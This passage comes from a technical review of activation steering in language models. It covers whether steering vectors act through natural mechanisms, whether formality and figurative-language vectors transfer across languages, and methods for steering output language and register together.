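Steering with the vector makes the network classify both B inputs as A. For the first input, the vector works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. For the second, it works through unit 1, as a natural A input can. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the vector works through the network's normal way of recognising A for both inputs, but it does so only for the second.

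Grant and colleagues suggest moving the steered activation back to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs. In the example, this turns off unit 3, and the class no longer changes. But it also cancels the effect on the second B input, which used a normal unit. So an effect can disappear after this correction even if it didn't come from a hidden pathway.

An intervention may also appear safe in one context and have unintended effects in another. When Grant and colleagues added a number representing the context to the example, the steered input was classified as A for some values and as an unrelated class C for others, including values at which no natural input would give C. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts. The 20 short openings used to test register, about films, coffee and parties, cover a narrow range.

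The objection clearly applies to the steering of Gemma, where the pushes are large and the negative ones go beyond anything the ten features could produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues more generally that random vectors and differences of means almost surely take activations to states that no prompt produces. That alone gives little reason for concern. Prompts of a given length produce a finite number of states in a continuous space, so almost any push misses all of them, even a small, harmless one.

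How far steering moves the activations probably matters more. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of quality under strong steering by assuming that activations cluster near a curved surface and that later layers process them less reliably the further they are from it. The sharp rise in Gemma's perplexity above 100 is consistent with this explanation. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve with a mean of 300. Steering in a straight line towards a mean of 700 passed through a mean of 500, as intended, but the predictions there were spread too widely. Steering along the curve that the natural activations follow kept the spread about right. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn such curves from data. Nobody has established whether formality in Gemma lies along a straight line or a curve.

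### Replies to the objection

But hidden pathways may be rare in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for them in four unmodified models with up to seven billion parameters. Most of their tasks had two possible answers, such as "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king or a queen. When changing an activation made the model switch its answer, they reran the later layers while keeping each neuron within the range it has when the model gives that answer naturally. They counted the switch as dependent on abnormal activity if this removed more than a typical margin between the two answers. For standard interventions, including adding differences of means, this happened in at most 0.8% of successful switches.

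Liu and Chen also planted hidden pathways in the same models to measure what their check can miss. The check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on a planted pathway when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. It also covers only some of the neurons at the last token and ignores pathways that run through attention. The low rate is therefore some evidence against hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range, but almost none against those that only produce abnormal combinations. The tasks were also far simpler than writing a sentence in a given register.

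Their planted pathways also show that closeness to natural activations is a poor guide to whether an intervention works through a natural mechanism. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that succeeded normally. Keeping α small would therefore not guarantee a natural mechanism.

Kialy and colleagues chose their ten slang features by their activity on real text and did not adjust them to lower a formality score, so their vector is less likely to work through a shortcut. Training a direction selects for whatever works, including shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained a direction specifically to change the pronoun, in models where the planted pathways drove single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes went mainly through those pathways. Hidden pathways can still arise without training, as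 the difference of means in the three-unit example shows.

The more important reply, as both Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen point out, is that the objection matters only for some claims. Someone who only wants casual output needs the vector to be sufficient to produce it, and an unusual route inside the model does no harm if the text is good. But the claim that Gemma normally sets its register with these features depends on whether it normally takes that route. The fluent slang in the output must come from what the model learned in training, so at least the last steps are probably ones it normally uses. It is still unclear whether these ten features ordinarily start those steps.

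Answering this would require smaller, more natural changes to the activations. A researcher could record the activations of the ten features while Gemma writes casually without steering, then set the features to those values while it writes formally. Kialy and colleagues propose this kind of experiment, called activation patching, as a next step. Applying Liu and Chen's check as well would require a choice between two answers, such as whether the model continues with "gonna" or "going to". If values from ordinary casual text changed that choice, and the later neurons stayed within their normal ranges, the vector would seem much more likely to be part of how the model normally sets its register.

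## Transfer to languages left out of the derivation

The vector that made Gemma write more casually in English, Hebrew and Russian also did so in the six languages that Kialy and colleagues did not use to derive it. On average, the effect was nearly as strong in those six as in the source languages, although its size in any one language is uncertain.

### Six held-out languages

The test in each held-out language used the same 20 sentence openings and six coefficients as in the source languages, giving 120 completions per language. Native speakers translated the openings into German, and GPT-4o translated them into the other five languages. The table shows how formality correlated with the coefficient at layer 20. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report with the standard formula for 120 independent completions.

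| Language | Source language? | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | No | −0.508 | −0.63 to −0.36 |
| English | Yes | −0.506 | −0.63 to −0.36 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 | −0.63 to −0.36 |
| Thai | No | −0.499 | −0.62 to −0.35 |
| German | No | −0.458 | −0.59 to −0.30 |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 | −0.57 to −0.28 |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 | −0.56 to −0.27 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 | −0.54 to −0.24 |
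| Georgian | No | −0.328 | −0.48 to −0.16 |

Across the six held-out languages, mean formality fell from 0.548 at α = −150, the strongest formal setting, to 0.245 at α = 100, the strongest informal setting. Most of the drop occurred between α = 0 and α = 100, even though the largest formal coefficient was 1.5 times the size of the largest informal one. This fits the data used to derive the vector, which included no deliberate sample of formal writing.

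Japanese responded as strongly as English. More than half of the instances used to find the features were in Hebrew, yet Hebrew responded less strongly than five of the six held-out languages. The average correlation was −0.47 for the source languages and −0.44 for the held-out ones, so including a language's data in the derivation seems to have strengthened its response only slightly.

The order of the languages is much less certain than the overall effect. The gap between Japanese and Georgian is the largest of the 15 gaps between held-out languages. Chance would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time for a single pair picked in advance, and more often for the largest of 15. An earlier version of the paper, which used partly different features and more Hebrew data, put Amharic well below Hindi, but the final version puts it slightly above. Japanese came first and Georgian last among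 the held-out languages in both versions, though Georgian could also come last because GPT-4o-mini is bad at scoring Georgian text.

Relatedness to a source language made no visible difference. German is Germanic, like English, and Amharic is Semitic, like Hebrew, while Japanese, Thai and Georgian have no known relatives among the source languages. The two groups had almost exactly the same average correlation.

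The evidence for transfer is strongest in German, the only held-out language in which the researchers tested random vectors and compared the judge's scores with a person's. In Japanese, a count of verb endings could replace the judge, since the share of plain endings should rise with α if the vector works.

### Steering one language with features from two others

Kialy and colleagues also ran what they describe as a stricter test on the source languages. To steer English, they took the features in the top 20 by Δ for both Hebrew and Russian and removed any that were also in English's top 20. They then averaged the decoder vectors of the remaining features, as before. They made the vectors for Hebrew and Russian in the same way. The table compares these vectors with those made from the features shared by all three languages.

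| Steered language | Layer 20, two languages | Layer 20, three languages | Layer 9, two languages | Layer 9, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.724 | −0.506 | −0.701 | −0.623 |
| Hebrew | −0.768 | −0.398 | −0.675 | −0.637 |
| Russian | −0.770 | −0.505 | −0.628 | −0.631 |

At layer 20, the two-language vectors appear to work much better than the three-language vector, which is odd because they leave out the steered language's own best features. The two columns may not be comparable, though, because Kialy and colleagues don't state which coefficients they used with the two-language vectors, and the three-language vector also reached −0.791 in English when they used only three coefficients. The p-values for the two-language vectors at layer 20 are below 10⁻¹⁹, which would take more than 100 completions per language. This rules out three coefficients with 20 openings and fits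 six, but they may not be the same six used with the three-language vector.

Another reason to doubt the large gap at layer 20 is that the two-language and three-language results may come from different runs. The earlier version of the paper has the same two-language correlations, but its three-language vector scored −0.703 in English, −0.737 in Hebrew and −0.732 in Russian, only slightly below them. The large gap appeared when the three-language figures changed. At layer 9, the figures are the same in both versions, and the gap is never more than 0.08.

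If some of the advantage is real, the number of features could explain it. With the ten shared features, α = 100 amounts to raising each by about 22, whereas with two features at right angles it would raise each by about 71. Top-20 lists also exclude the weaker features that top-100 lists include. Kialy and colleagues don't report how many features each two-language vector contained.

Removing a language's top 20 features is a fairly weak way to exclude that language. The shared set came from top-100 lists, so a feature that ranks 15th in Hebrew, 12th in Russian and 30th in English is in the shared set and can also be in the vector that steers English.

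Leaving English out of the derivation also does not remove English vocabulary from the vector. Under the selection rule, the vector that steered English included feature 115163, which had a Δ of zero in English but favours casual English words such as "gonna", so it may be unsurprising that adding the vector makes English more casual. The result shows that researchers can find a useful direction without using English slang, but not that the direction is independent of English.

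The Russian result is more informative. In the lists from the earlier version, only features 35440 and 93521 are in the top ten for both English and Hebrew. Both are also in Russian's top ten, so the selection rule removes them. Every feature left to steer Russian ranks between 11th and 20th in English, Hebrew or both. If the lists have changed little since then, features well below the top of the ranking were enough to steer Russian, which is further evidence that Δ poorly predicts how well a feature steers.

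### Switches to English

According to a language-identification program, about 90% of the 1,080 steered completions stayed in the language of the prompt. Most of the others were in English, and switching was more common under informal steering. The share that stayed in the prompt's language was above 95% for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and above 80% for each of the other six languages. Given the overall figure, about one completion in eight must have switched in those six languages on average.

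English is one of those six, although an English completion can't switch to English. Some English completions may have switched to other languages, but Kialy and colleagues found only isolated switches of that kind. The program probably misidentified the language of some short or slangy texts, so the true rate of switching is probably somewhat below 10%.

The switches to English probably don't account for much of the fall in formality. If a quarter of the held-out completions at α = 100 were in English and the judge scored them at 0.1, the rest would average 0.29, compared with 0.245 for all of them together. Even if half were in English, the rest would average 0.39, still well below the 0.548 under strong formal steering. The effect on a single language could be larger, but Kialy and colleagues don't break the switches down by both language and coefficient.

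Kialy and colleagues link the switches to the English words that the features favour. Their published examples of native slang, such as the Russian *krutym* ("awesome"), all come from Hebrew and Russian, both source languages. Examples from Thai, Georgian or the other held-out languages would be better evidence that the vector triggers each language's own casual wording, but they publish none. Simpler words, shorter sentences or an exclamation mark could also lower the score.

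### English style vectors in Finnish

In *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors* (2025), Leino and Karlgren tested transfer with differences of means instead of autoencoder features. They derived two style vectors from English text and applied them while a chat version of Poro answered questions in Finnish. Poro is an open model with 34 billion parameters, trained on both languages.

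To collect examples of a conversational style, Leino and Karlgren searched English podcast transcripts for words such as "gonna", "yeah" and "dude" and kept 157 passages. They used another language model, Mistral Large 2, to correct the transcription errors and write two new versions of each passage, one formal and one exaggeratedly cheerful, which they called "jolly". They averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, not only the last one, and added the resulting vectors at every layer. They then rescaled the residual stream to its original length, so steering changed only its direction.

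Mistral Large 2 was also the judge. For 100 questions in each language, it compared the steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that fitted the style better. It made each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the result counted as a tie if its two choices differed.

| Style | Steered answer preferred in English | Steered answer preferred in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
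| Conversational | 92% (7% ties) | 83% (12% ties) |
| Jolly | 98% (1% ties) | 96% (3% ties) |

Both styles carried over to Finnish. The conversational style's win rate fell by nine percentage points, which is only just more than chance would explain with 100 questions per language. Win rates don't measure how far the style shifted. Finnish answers only half as jolly as the English ones could still win nearly every comparison with a neutral answer. The same model wrote the jolly examples and judged the results, so its judgments may reflect how well the answers matched its own version of jolliness.

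The examples suggest that the jolly style transferred so well because emojis and exclamation marks work in much the same way in English and Finnish, whereas conversational language differs between the two in words and grammar. When asked in Finnish what ugly ducklings become, the steered model called them shiny, sparkling swans and added duck, rainbow and party popper emojis.

The conversational answer to the same question was "Heistä tulee joutsenia!" ("They become swans!"), and the judge preferred it to the unsteered answer. It is short and ends in an exclamation mark, but it contains nothing specific to spoken Finnish. Standard Finnish uses *he* for people and *ne* for animals and things, and casual speakers often use *ne* for people too. The steered model did the opposite, using a form of *he* for ducklings.

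In other cases, the conversational vector damaged the Finnish. Leino and Karlgren show an answer about who said that only the dead have seen the end of war, in which one word has the wrong case ending and a clause is missing a word. The judge preferred this answer to the unsteered one too. The answer also includes "ihmiset aina laittaa" ("people always put"), which combines a plural subject with a singular verb. This looks like an error, but Finns commonly do it in casual speech. Such forms make it hard to tell a successful change of register from broken grammar, and someone who checked only for standard Finnish would mark both as failures.

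Steering too strongly also broke the English output. With a coefficient about 40% larger than in the main test, an answer about astrology turned into endless repetitions of "you're gonna". "Gonna" was one of the words Leino and Karlgren had searched for, so the vector seems to have captured their word selection as well as the style.

They also made a vector for the output language from 997 English-Finnish translation pairs. With it, Poro answered English questions in Finnish. These answers averaged 3.67 for fluency on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.89 for unsteered answers to Finnish questions. Accuracy fell from 2.80 to 2.47 on a similar scale. A model can therefore have one direction that changes the style and another that changes the language. Gurgurov and colleagues later combined the two kinds of vector.

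### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Emojis transfer easily because they belong to no particular language. Idioms are a harder case because many have no word-for-word equivalent in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Like slang, figurative language depends partly on expressions that a model has to learn separately in each language, though it is not a register, since a metaphor can be formal or casual.

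The experiments used Qwen3 8B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The vector for each language and category was the mean activation on figurative sentences minus the mean on literal photo captions, usually with 500 of each. It was added at one layer while the model processed the prompt, but not while it generated text. The prompt was an instruction to continue a photo caption, with no mention of figurative language. A language model then judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. On 800 English and Chinese outputs, its labels matched a person's 93.5% of the time.

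Within a single language, steering produced a statistically significant increase in the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech in 61 of 88 combinations of model, language and category, and no significant decrease in any. To test transfer, Liu and colleagues applied each vector to every other language with data for that category, which gave 408 comparisons. On average, the share rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. It increased significantly in 233 comparisons and decreased significantly in six.

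| Category | Comparisons | Without steering | With a vector from another language | Significant increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 |

Sarcasm barely transferred, but it was hard to produce even within one language, where steering had a significant effect in only 6 of 16 cases. Sarcasm also rarely suits the continuation of a photo caption. The low transfer is therefore weak evidence that sarcasm in particular is tied to single languages.

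Liu and colleagues tested random vectors in all six languages, while Kialy and colleagues tested them in only one of their held-out languages. The next table gives the results for the smaller Qwen model, averaged over the available categories. "Mean of the others" is the average of the vectors from all the other languages. "Own, shared part removed" is the language's own vector without the part it shares with that mean.

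| Language | No steering | Random vector | Own vector | One other language | Mean of the others | Own, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 13.8% | 21.9% | 26.0% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 15.0% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% | 19.4% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 8.2% | 23.2% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
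| German | 7.8% | 7.6% | 20.2% | 27.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |

Random vectors had little effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. In English, Spanish and German, vectors from other languages worked better than the language's own. Similarly, Hebrew's own data gave it no advantage in the formality experiment. This is probably because the datasets differ in quality and content as well as in language. For example, German had only 200 metaphors, so its vector may be a poor estimate of the direction for metaphor.

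### Combining vectors and removing what they share

To remove the shared part, Liu and colleagues subtracted the language's own vector's projection onto the mean of the others. If v is the language's own vector and m is the mean, both of length one, the remainder is

r = v − (v · m)m

They then scaled r back to length one, so all the vectors in the comparison shift the activations by the same amount. If v · m were 0.8, for example, r would have a length of 0.6 before scaling. The scaled r still has no component along the mean.

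Across the four models, the mean of the other languages' vectors matched or beat a language's own vector in 15 of 24 averages. Removing the shared part from the language's own vector made it less effective in all 24. Much of what makes these vectors work is therefore common to several languages.

The remainder still raised the rate above that of unsteered text in 52 of 88 cases. The clearest example is Italian metaphor in the smaller Qwen model, where the full vector added 55.8 percentage points and the remainder added 48.0. This could reflect something specific to Italian metaphors or merely to the Italian dataset. In English and Spanish, the remainder lowered the rate of metaphor in all four models.

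A further control makes it less clear what the languages share. For English and Chinese, Liu and colleagues replaced the mean vector with an average over the wrong categories, for example using vectors for idiom, irony and sarcasm to try to produce metaphors. Without steering, 16.1% of continuations had the intended figure of speech. The right category raised this to 25.3% and the wrong ones to 22.8%, so almost three quarters of the gain didn't depend on the category. The vectors may mostly make the text more expressive in general, or less like a photo caption.

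Every vector also contains the difference between a caption and other kinds of text. Liu and colleagues addressed this for metaphor with 50 English and 50 Chinese sentence pairs, each expressing one meaning figuratively and literally, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." In the smaller Qwen model, the vector from the Chinese pairs raised the rate of metaphor in English from 30% to 83%, and the vector from the English pairs raised it in Chinese from 49% to 83%. A language model wrote the pairs and the test used only 100 prompts per language, but these results are the best evidence in the study that the transfer is not just an effect of the captions.

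### What idioms add to the evidence on slang

A Chinese idiom translated word for word would rarely be an idiom in English. So when a vector from one language increases idioms in another, the model probably draws on idioms it learned in the second language. Of the 120 comparisons for idiom, 72 showed a significant increase and none showed a significant decrease. This makes it more plausible that a vector derived from Hebrew or Russian slang could trigger native slang in Thai, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from other models and concerns idioms rather than slang.

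The published examples are weaker evidence than the counts. Steering with a Spanish idiom vector made Llama describe a boy who "grinned from ear to ear". This is a common English idiom, but Spanish has the same one, *de oreja a oreja*, so the example doesn't show whether the idiom is native or translated. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting only idioms that have no close equivalent in the source language. For register, they could count only slang words that have no counterpart in English.

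Transfer can depend heavily on the language the model is writing in, as the results for Bengali show. In the smaller Qwen model, vectors from Bengali raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by 22.6 percentage points, averaged over idiom, metaphor and irony. This was more than vectors from any other language did, but vectors from other languages lowered the rate in Bengali by 0.7 points. When Liu and colleagues asked this model directly for figurative language, it complied in only 20.8% of Bengali cases, compared with 45% to 66% in the other languages. The judge was also least accurate in Bengali. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the model's or the judge's weakness in the target language rather than a problem with the vector.

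Steering also substantially reduced the quality of the text. In the transfer tests with the smaller Qwen model, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose by 11.4 percentage points, while the share that the judge rated as mostly or completely incoherent rose by 19.4 points, from 1.5% to 20.9%. The share that had the intended figure of speech and were also reasonably coherent rose by 9.4 points, so most of the new figurative text was still readable.

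## Setting the register and the output language together

Someone who asks a question in German and wants a casual answer in Korean has to change both the language and the register of the output. Leino and Karlgren had a vector for each purpose, but they tested the two separately. Adding both at once is simple in principle:

h' = h + α_L v_L + α_R v_R

Here v_L is a vector for the output language and v_R is a vector for informal register, each with its own coefficient. Two vectors can work badly together even if each works well alone.

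### Why two vectors interfere

The language vector and the register vector may overlap. Suppose both have length one, their cosine similarity is −0.3, and the coefficients are 10 for Korean and 5 for informal register. The language vector then moves the residual stream by 10 × (−0.3) = −3 along the informal direction, which leaves a shift of 2 instead of the intended 5. Such an overlap is conceivable in Korean and Japanese because Gurgurov and colleagues derived their language vectors from the last token of each text, and sentences in these languages end with the verb form that marks politeness. If the Korean texts were mostly formal, the Korean vector might carry some of that formality too, though the paper doesn't test this.

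Vectors at right angles can also interfere. Pushes of 10 and 5 combine into one of about 11.2, so two pushes that are each just within the usable range may together make the text incoherent. Researchers also tend to choose each coefficient without the other vector present. Because the later layers don't respond in proportion to a push, the effect of both vectors may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues name interference and this assumption of additivity as the main difficulties in controlling several properties at once. Their alternative, K-Steering, trains one non-linear classifier for all the properties and uses its gradients to find a steering direction while the model writes.

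Steering at a constant strength also doesn't adjust for what the model has already written. Once the model has written a few Korean words, more Korean becomes likely, so keeping the language vector at full strength helps little and risks damaging the output.

### Adjusting the strength at every token

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) looked for a better schedule in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, using Mistral 7B. To derive a vector, they gave the model four example answers that showed a property, then four that showed its opposite, and took the difference in activations. They averaged this difference over 30 such pairs of prompts, separately for each step of the answer. They added the resulting vector to the outputs of the attention heads in every layer, not to the residual stream.

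Steering only the first token failed for language. Asked in English for two types of desert biome, the model began with the Italian word *Due* ("two"), as intended, and then carried on in English: "Due to the arid climate, deserts are characterized by extreme temperature". Constant steering kept the answer in Italian, but at four times the normal strength the Italian was nonsense. A third schedule let the strength fall steadily over an answer of M tokens:

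α_i = α_max · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1))

The steering strength falls from α_max at the first token to zero at the last. This gave good control of the output language with less damage. Formality was harder to steer without damage. Even weak steering raised perplexity considerably in both directions, whether the strength was constant or falling.

Since no schedule suited every property, Scalena and colleagues let the model's own predictions set the strength. At every token, they compared the probabilities for the next token with and without the steering vector. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

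D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. D is zero if the distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. The method steers strongly when D is large, because the vector would still change what the model writes, and weakly when D is small, because the text already has the intended properties.

For example, suppose the model has to choose between an Italian word and an English one. At the start, it gives the Italian word a probability of 0.1 without steering and 0.9 with it, so D is about 1.76. A few words later, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.90, and D is about 0.01. The language vector can then fade out while the register vector continues at full strength, because each property has its own divergence.

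Scalena and colleagues report that this gave strong control over several properties with little loss of fluency. However, the method runs the model twice for every token, and they tested it on one model. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that it also sets the strength for each property without allowing for how the other vectors change the activations.

The formality results are interesting mainly because they show how unequal the formal and informal directions are. Mistral wrote formally by default, so even a push toward formality at the first token appeared to succeed. Subtracting the formal vector made the text less formal than usual, but subtracting the informal vector had no such visible effect because there was little informality to remove. The examples of formality were in English, Italian and French, so these experiments did not depend on an English vector working in another language.

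### A layer for each vector

Earlier attempts to add several constant vectors had mixed results. In one study, vectors added at a single layer disrupted each other, while in another, two vectors worked when they were added at different layers. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach more widely, in two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They didn't study formality, and the closest property they combined with language was conciseness, which, like formality, affects how an answer is written more than what it is about.

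They derived the language vectors from 260 sentences per language and the conciseness vector from 540 pairs of prompts, one with an instruction such as "Be concise" and one without. Language steering worked best at an early layer and conciseness steering at a middle one. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector after layer 6 and the conciseness vector after layer 14. They scored the steered answers to 70 English questions with the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the right language, their relevance, and how much shorter they were than unsteered answers.

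Each vector worked well alone, but the combination generally scored below a prompt that asked for both properties, and the results varied widely between languages. One answer that the paper presents as successful is rather poor. When asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, Llama 3.1 8B replied in German with two short lines that contain two wrong articles (*Kein Infektion* and *Kein Krankheit* instead of *Keine*) and don't mention herd immunity.

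Kang and colleagues attribute the weak results to overlap between the language and conciseness vectors, which have a slightly positive cosine similarity in the later layers, especially in languages that the model splits into many tokens. This explanation is uncertain because they added the vectors in early and middle layers, where they found no overlap. Measuring length in tokens may also have contributed, since the same short answer takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

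### Gates that respond to the activations

Gurgurov and colleagues kept simple differences of means as their vectors and trained only the strength. They called the function that sets it a gate. For each property and each layer, it has the form

α = w · h + b

where h is the residual stream at the current token, w is a trained vector of the same length and b is a trained number. The model then receives h + αd, where d is the steering vector for the property, with length one. Suppose b is 3. If w · h is −1 at a formal word and −3 at a casual one, the gate pushes towards informal language with a strength of 2 at the formal word and not at all at the casual one. A gate can also produce a negative strength, which pushes the model away from the property.

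To train a gate, they gave the model answers that already had the desired property and adjusted w and b so that the steered model found these answers more probable. The model's weights and the vector d stayed the same. For informal register, the answers came from a larger Qwen model, and another model had checked that they were casual. Sixty answers and 32 training steps were enough; longer training didn't help. They added a penalty to stop the gates from shrinking to almost nothing:

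loss = prediction error + λ · average of (α − α*)²

The target α* is a constant strength that had worked well for that family of models, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the gate towards it.

To steer two properties at once, the model receives h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, and both gates calculate their strength from the same h. But a gate trained alone then receives activations that the other vector has altered in earlier layers. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore trained the gates a second time with both vectors active, so that each could adjust to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made both gates act much more strongly on the same tokens rather than dividing the tokens between them. The gates also had the same sign less often, 39% of the time compared with 71% before joint training, so one often subtracts its vector where the other adds its own.

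The tests covered nine models, nine output languages and 14 behaviours, which gives 126 combinations of language and behaviour. The questions were in a mixture of languages, and most behaviours, including formality, had 90 questions. The score is again a harmonic mean, which for most behaviours combines language, behaviour and relevance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 |
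| Joint training of the second gate only | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

ORBIT, which Ghasemi and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no training and rotates the activations instead of adding vectors to them. Results with the joint gates were also much more even across languages, with averages from 79.7 in Korean and Arabic to 85.3 in Spanish. With constant strength, the averages ranged from 26.5 in Arabic to 70.6 in English.

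These averages are weak evidence about register, because formal and informal language are only two of the 14 behaviours. For informal language, the ranking is almost reversed.

### Formal answers are too easy

When Gurgurov and colleagues steered formality alone, the gates averaged 99.3 at the formal end, which was not a real improvement on the near-perfect scores for prompting and constant-strength steering. No method scored below 94 on any model. The comparison has no score for unsteered answers, so we can't tell how much any method contributed.

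The formal scores are more useful as a test of interference. Because the model already writes formally without steering, a low score for a formal answer in a given language usually reflects a problem with the language or the relevance. Constant-strength steering averaged 82.5 for language alone and about 79 for language and formality together. Formality was nearly perfect, so including it should have raised the harmonic mean. The drop means that the formal vector slightly reduced the language or relevance scores.

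### Casual answers without a language vector

The informal end separates the methods clearly. The table gives the scores for informal register alone.

| Model | Prompting | Constant strength | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.6 | 57.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.9 | 56.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 | 57.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.6 | 68.2 | 7.5 |
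| Mistral 7B | 28.3 | 43.3 | 23.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 22.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.3 | 63.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.7 | 76.8 | 1.1 |
| Average | 41.5 | 48.1 | 15.4 |

Steering at constant strength beat prompting on six of the nine models, while gated steering lost to prompting on all nine. So constant strength, the simplest form of steering, is often worth trying for casual text, but there is no reason to steer for formal text.

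The comparison probably understates what prompting can do. Gurgurov and colleagues searched for the best coefficient for the vector but used only one prompt wording, which asked the model to respond "informally, in a relaxed, conversational way". A prompt that included examples or named the desired Korean speech style might do better.

The zero for Aya may be due more to the search than to the model. The largest coefficient tried on Aya was about 2% of the typical length of its residual stream, compared with 4% to 9% for the other models, so a larger coefficient might have worked.

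### Casual answers in a chosen language

The next table gives the scores for informal register and language together, averaged over the nine output languages.

| Model | Prompting | Constant strength | Joint gates | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.3 | 53.4 | 62.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.2 | 24.0 | 41.3 | 51.7 |
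| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.6 | 55.8 | 33.3 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 11.6 | 42.9 | 36.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 22.7 | 0.7 | about 2 | 67.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.6 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.1 | 73.2 | 13.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 44.7 | 33.2 | about 31 | 52.7 |

The joint gates, which were best by a wide margin across all behaviours, scored lower than prompting on seven of the nine models. ORBIT had the highest average, although it did poorly overall. It scored 67.4 on Aya, which shows that Aya can write casually under steering even though the constant vector scored zero on it.

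Scores in this table tend to be higher than those for register alone, even if the register is no better, because they include a third score for output language. For example, answers that score 0.2 for informality and 0.9 for relevance have a harmonic mean of 0.33. If they are also all in the right language, the third score is 1 and the mean rises to 0.42. The small rise for prompting, from 41.5 to 44.7, is therefore not evidence of improvement, and constant strength did more damage than its fall from 48.1 to 33.2 suggests.

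Some of that damage is unrelated to register. In Mistral, constant-strength steering averaged only about 51 for language alone, so it couldn't have done well at casual answers in a chosen language. Tuning may explain more of the damage, because Gurgurov and colleagues chose each constant coefficient with the other vector absent, but tuned ORBIT and trained the joint gates on each combination. Tuning the two constant coefficients together would be a fairer test.

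### An English vector in eight other languages

The behaviour vectors, including the one for formality, came entirely from English texts, so every casual answer in the other eight languages under constant steering strength depends on transfer from English. Gemma 2 9B is the most interesting model here because Kialy and colleagues also used it.

| Output language | Prompting | Constant strength | Joint gates | ORBIT |
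|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.4 | 74.1 | 62.9 | 90.3 |
| German | 71.1 | 79.9 | 3.3 | 76.8 |
| Spanish | 52.9 | 77.6 | 3.2 | 71.3 |
| Italian | 54.9 | 51.6 | 1.6 | 73.3 |
| Russian | 73.6 | 73.3 | 13.6 | 79.8 |
| Polish | 54.3 | 74.6 | 10.8 | 73.1 |
| Arabic | 54.3 | 71.8 | 12.2 | 39.5 |
| Japanese | 61.8 | 76.4 | 13.6 | 71.3 |
| Korean | 74.2 | 79.2 | 3.3 | 71.3 |

At constant strength, the English vector worked as well in German, Japanese and Korean as in English. This supports the main finding of Kialy and colleagues with a different kind of vector, a different judge and different questions. It also removes one doubt about their scores, because a casual English reply to a request for Korean now gets no credit for language. The judge remains a weak point, and there was no comparison with random vectors.

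Each score is based on 90 answers, so small gaps, such as the five points between prompting and constant strength in Korean, could be due to chance. The gap of nearly 15 points in Japanese is less likely to be.

Transfer looks weaker across all nine models. With constant steering strength, casual answers scored an average of 49 in English and 31 in the other languages, ranging from 21 in Italian to 39 in Spanish. But English had a similar lead across all 14 behaviours, with an average of 70.6 compared with 46.9 for the other languages, most likely because models are easier to steer into English than into Arabic or Russian. The combined score doesn't isolate the register vector's contribution to the remaining gap.

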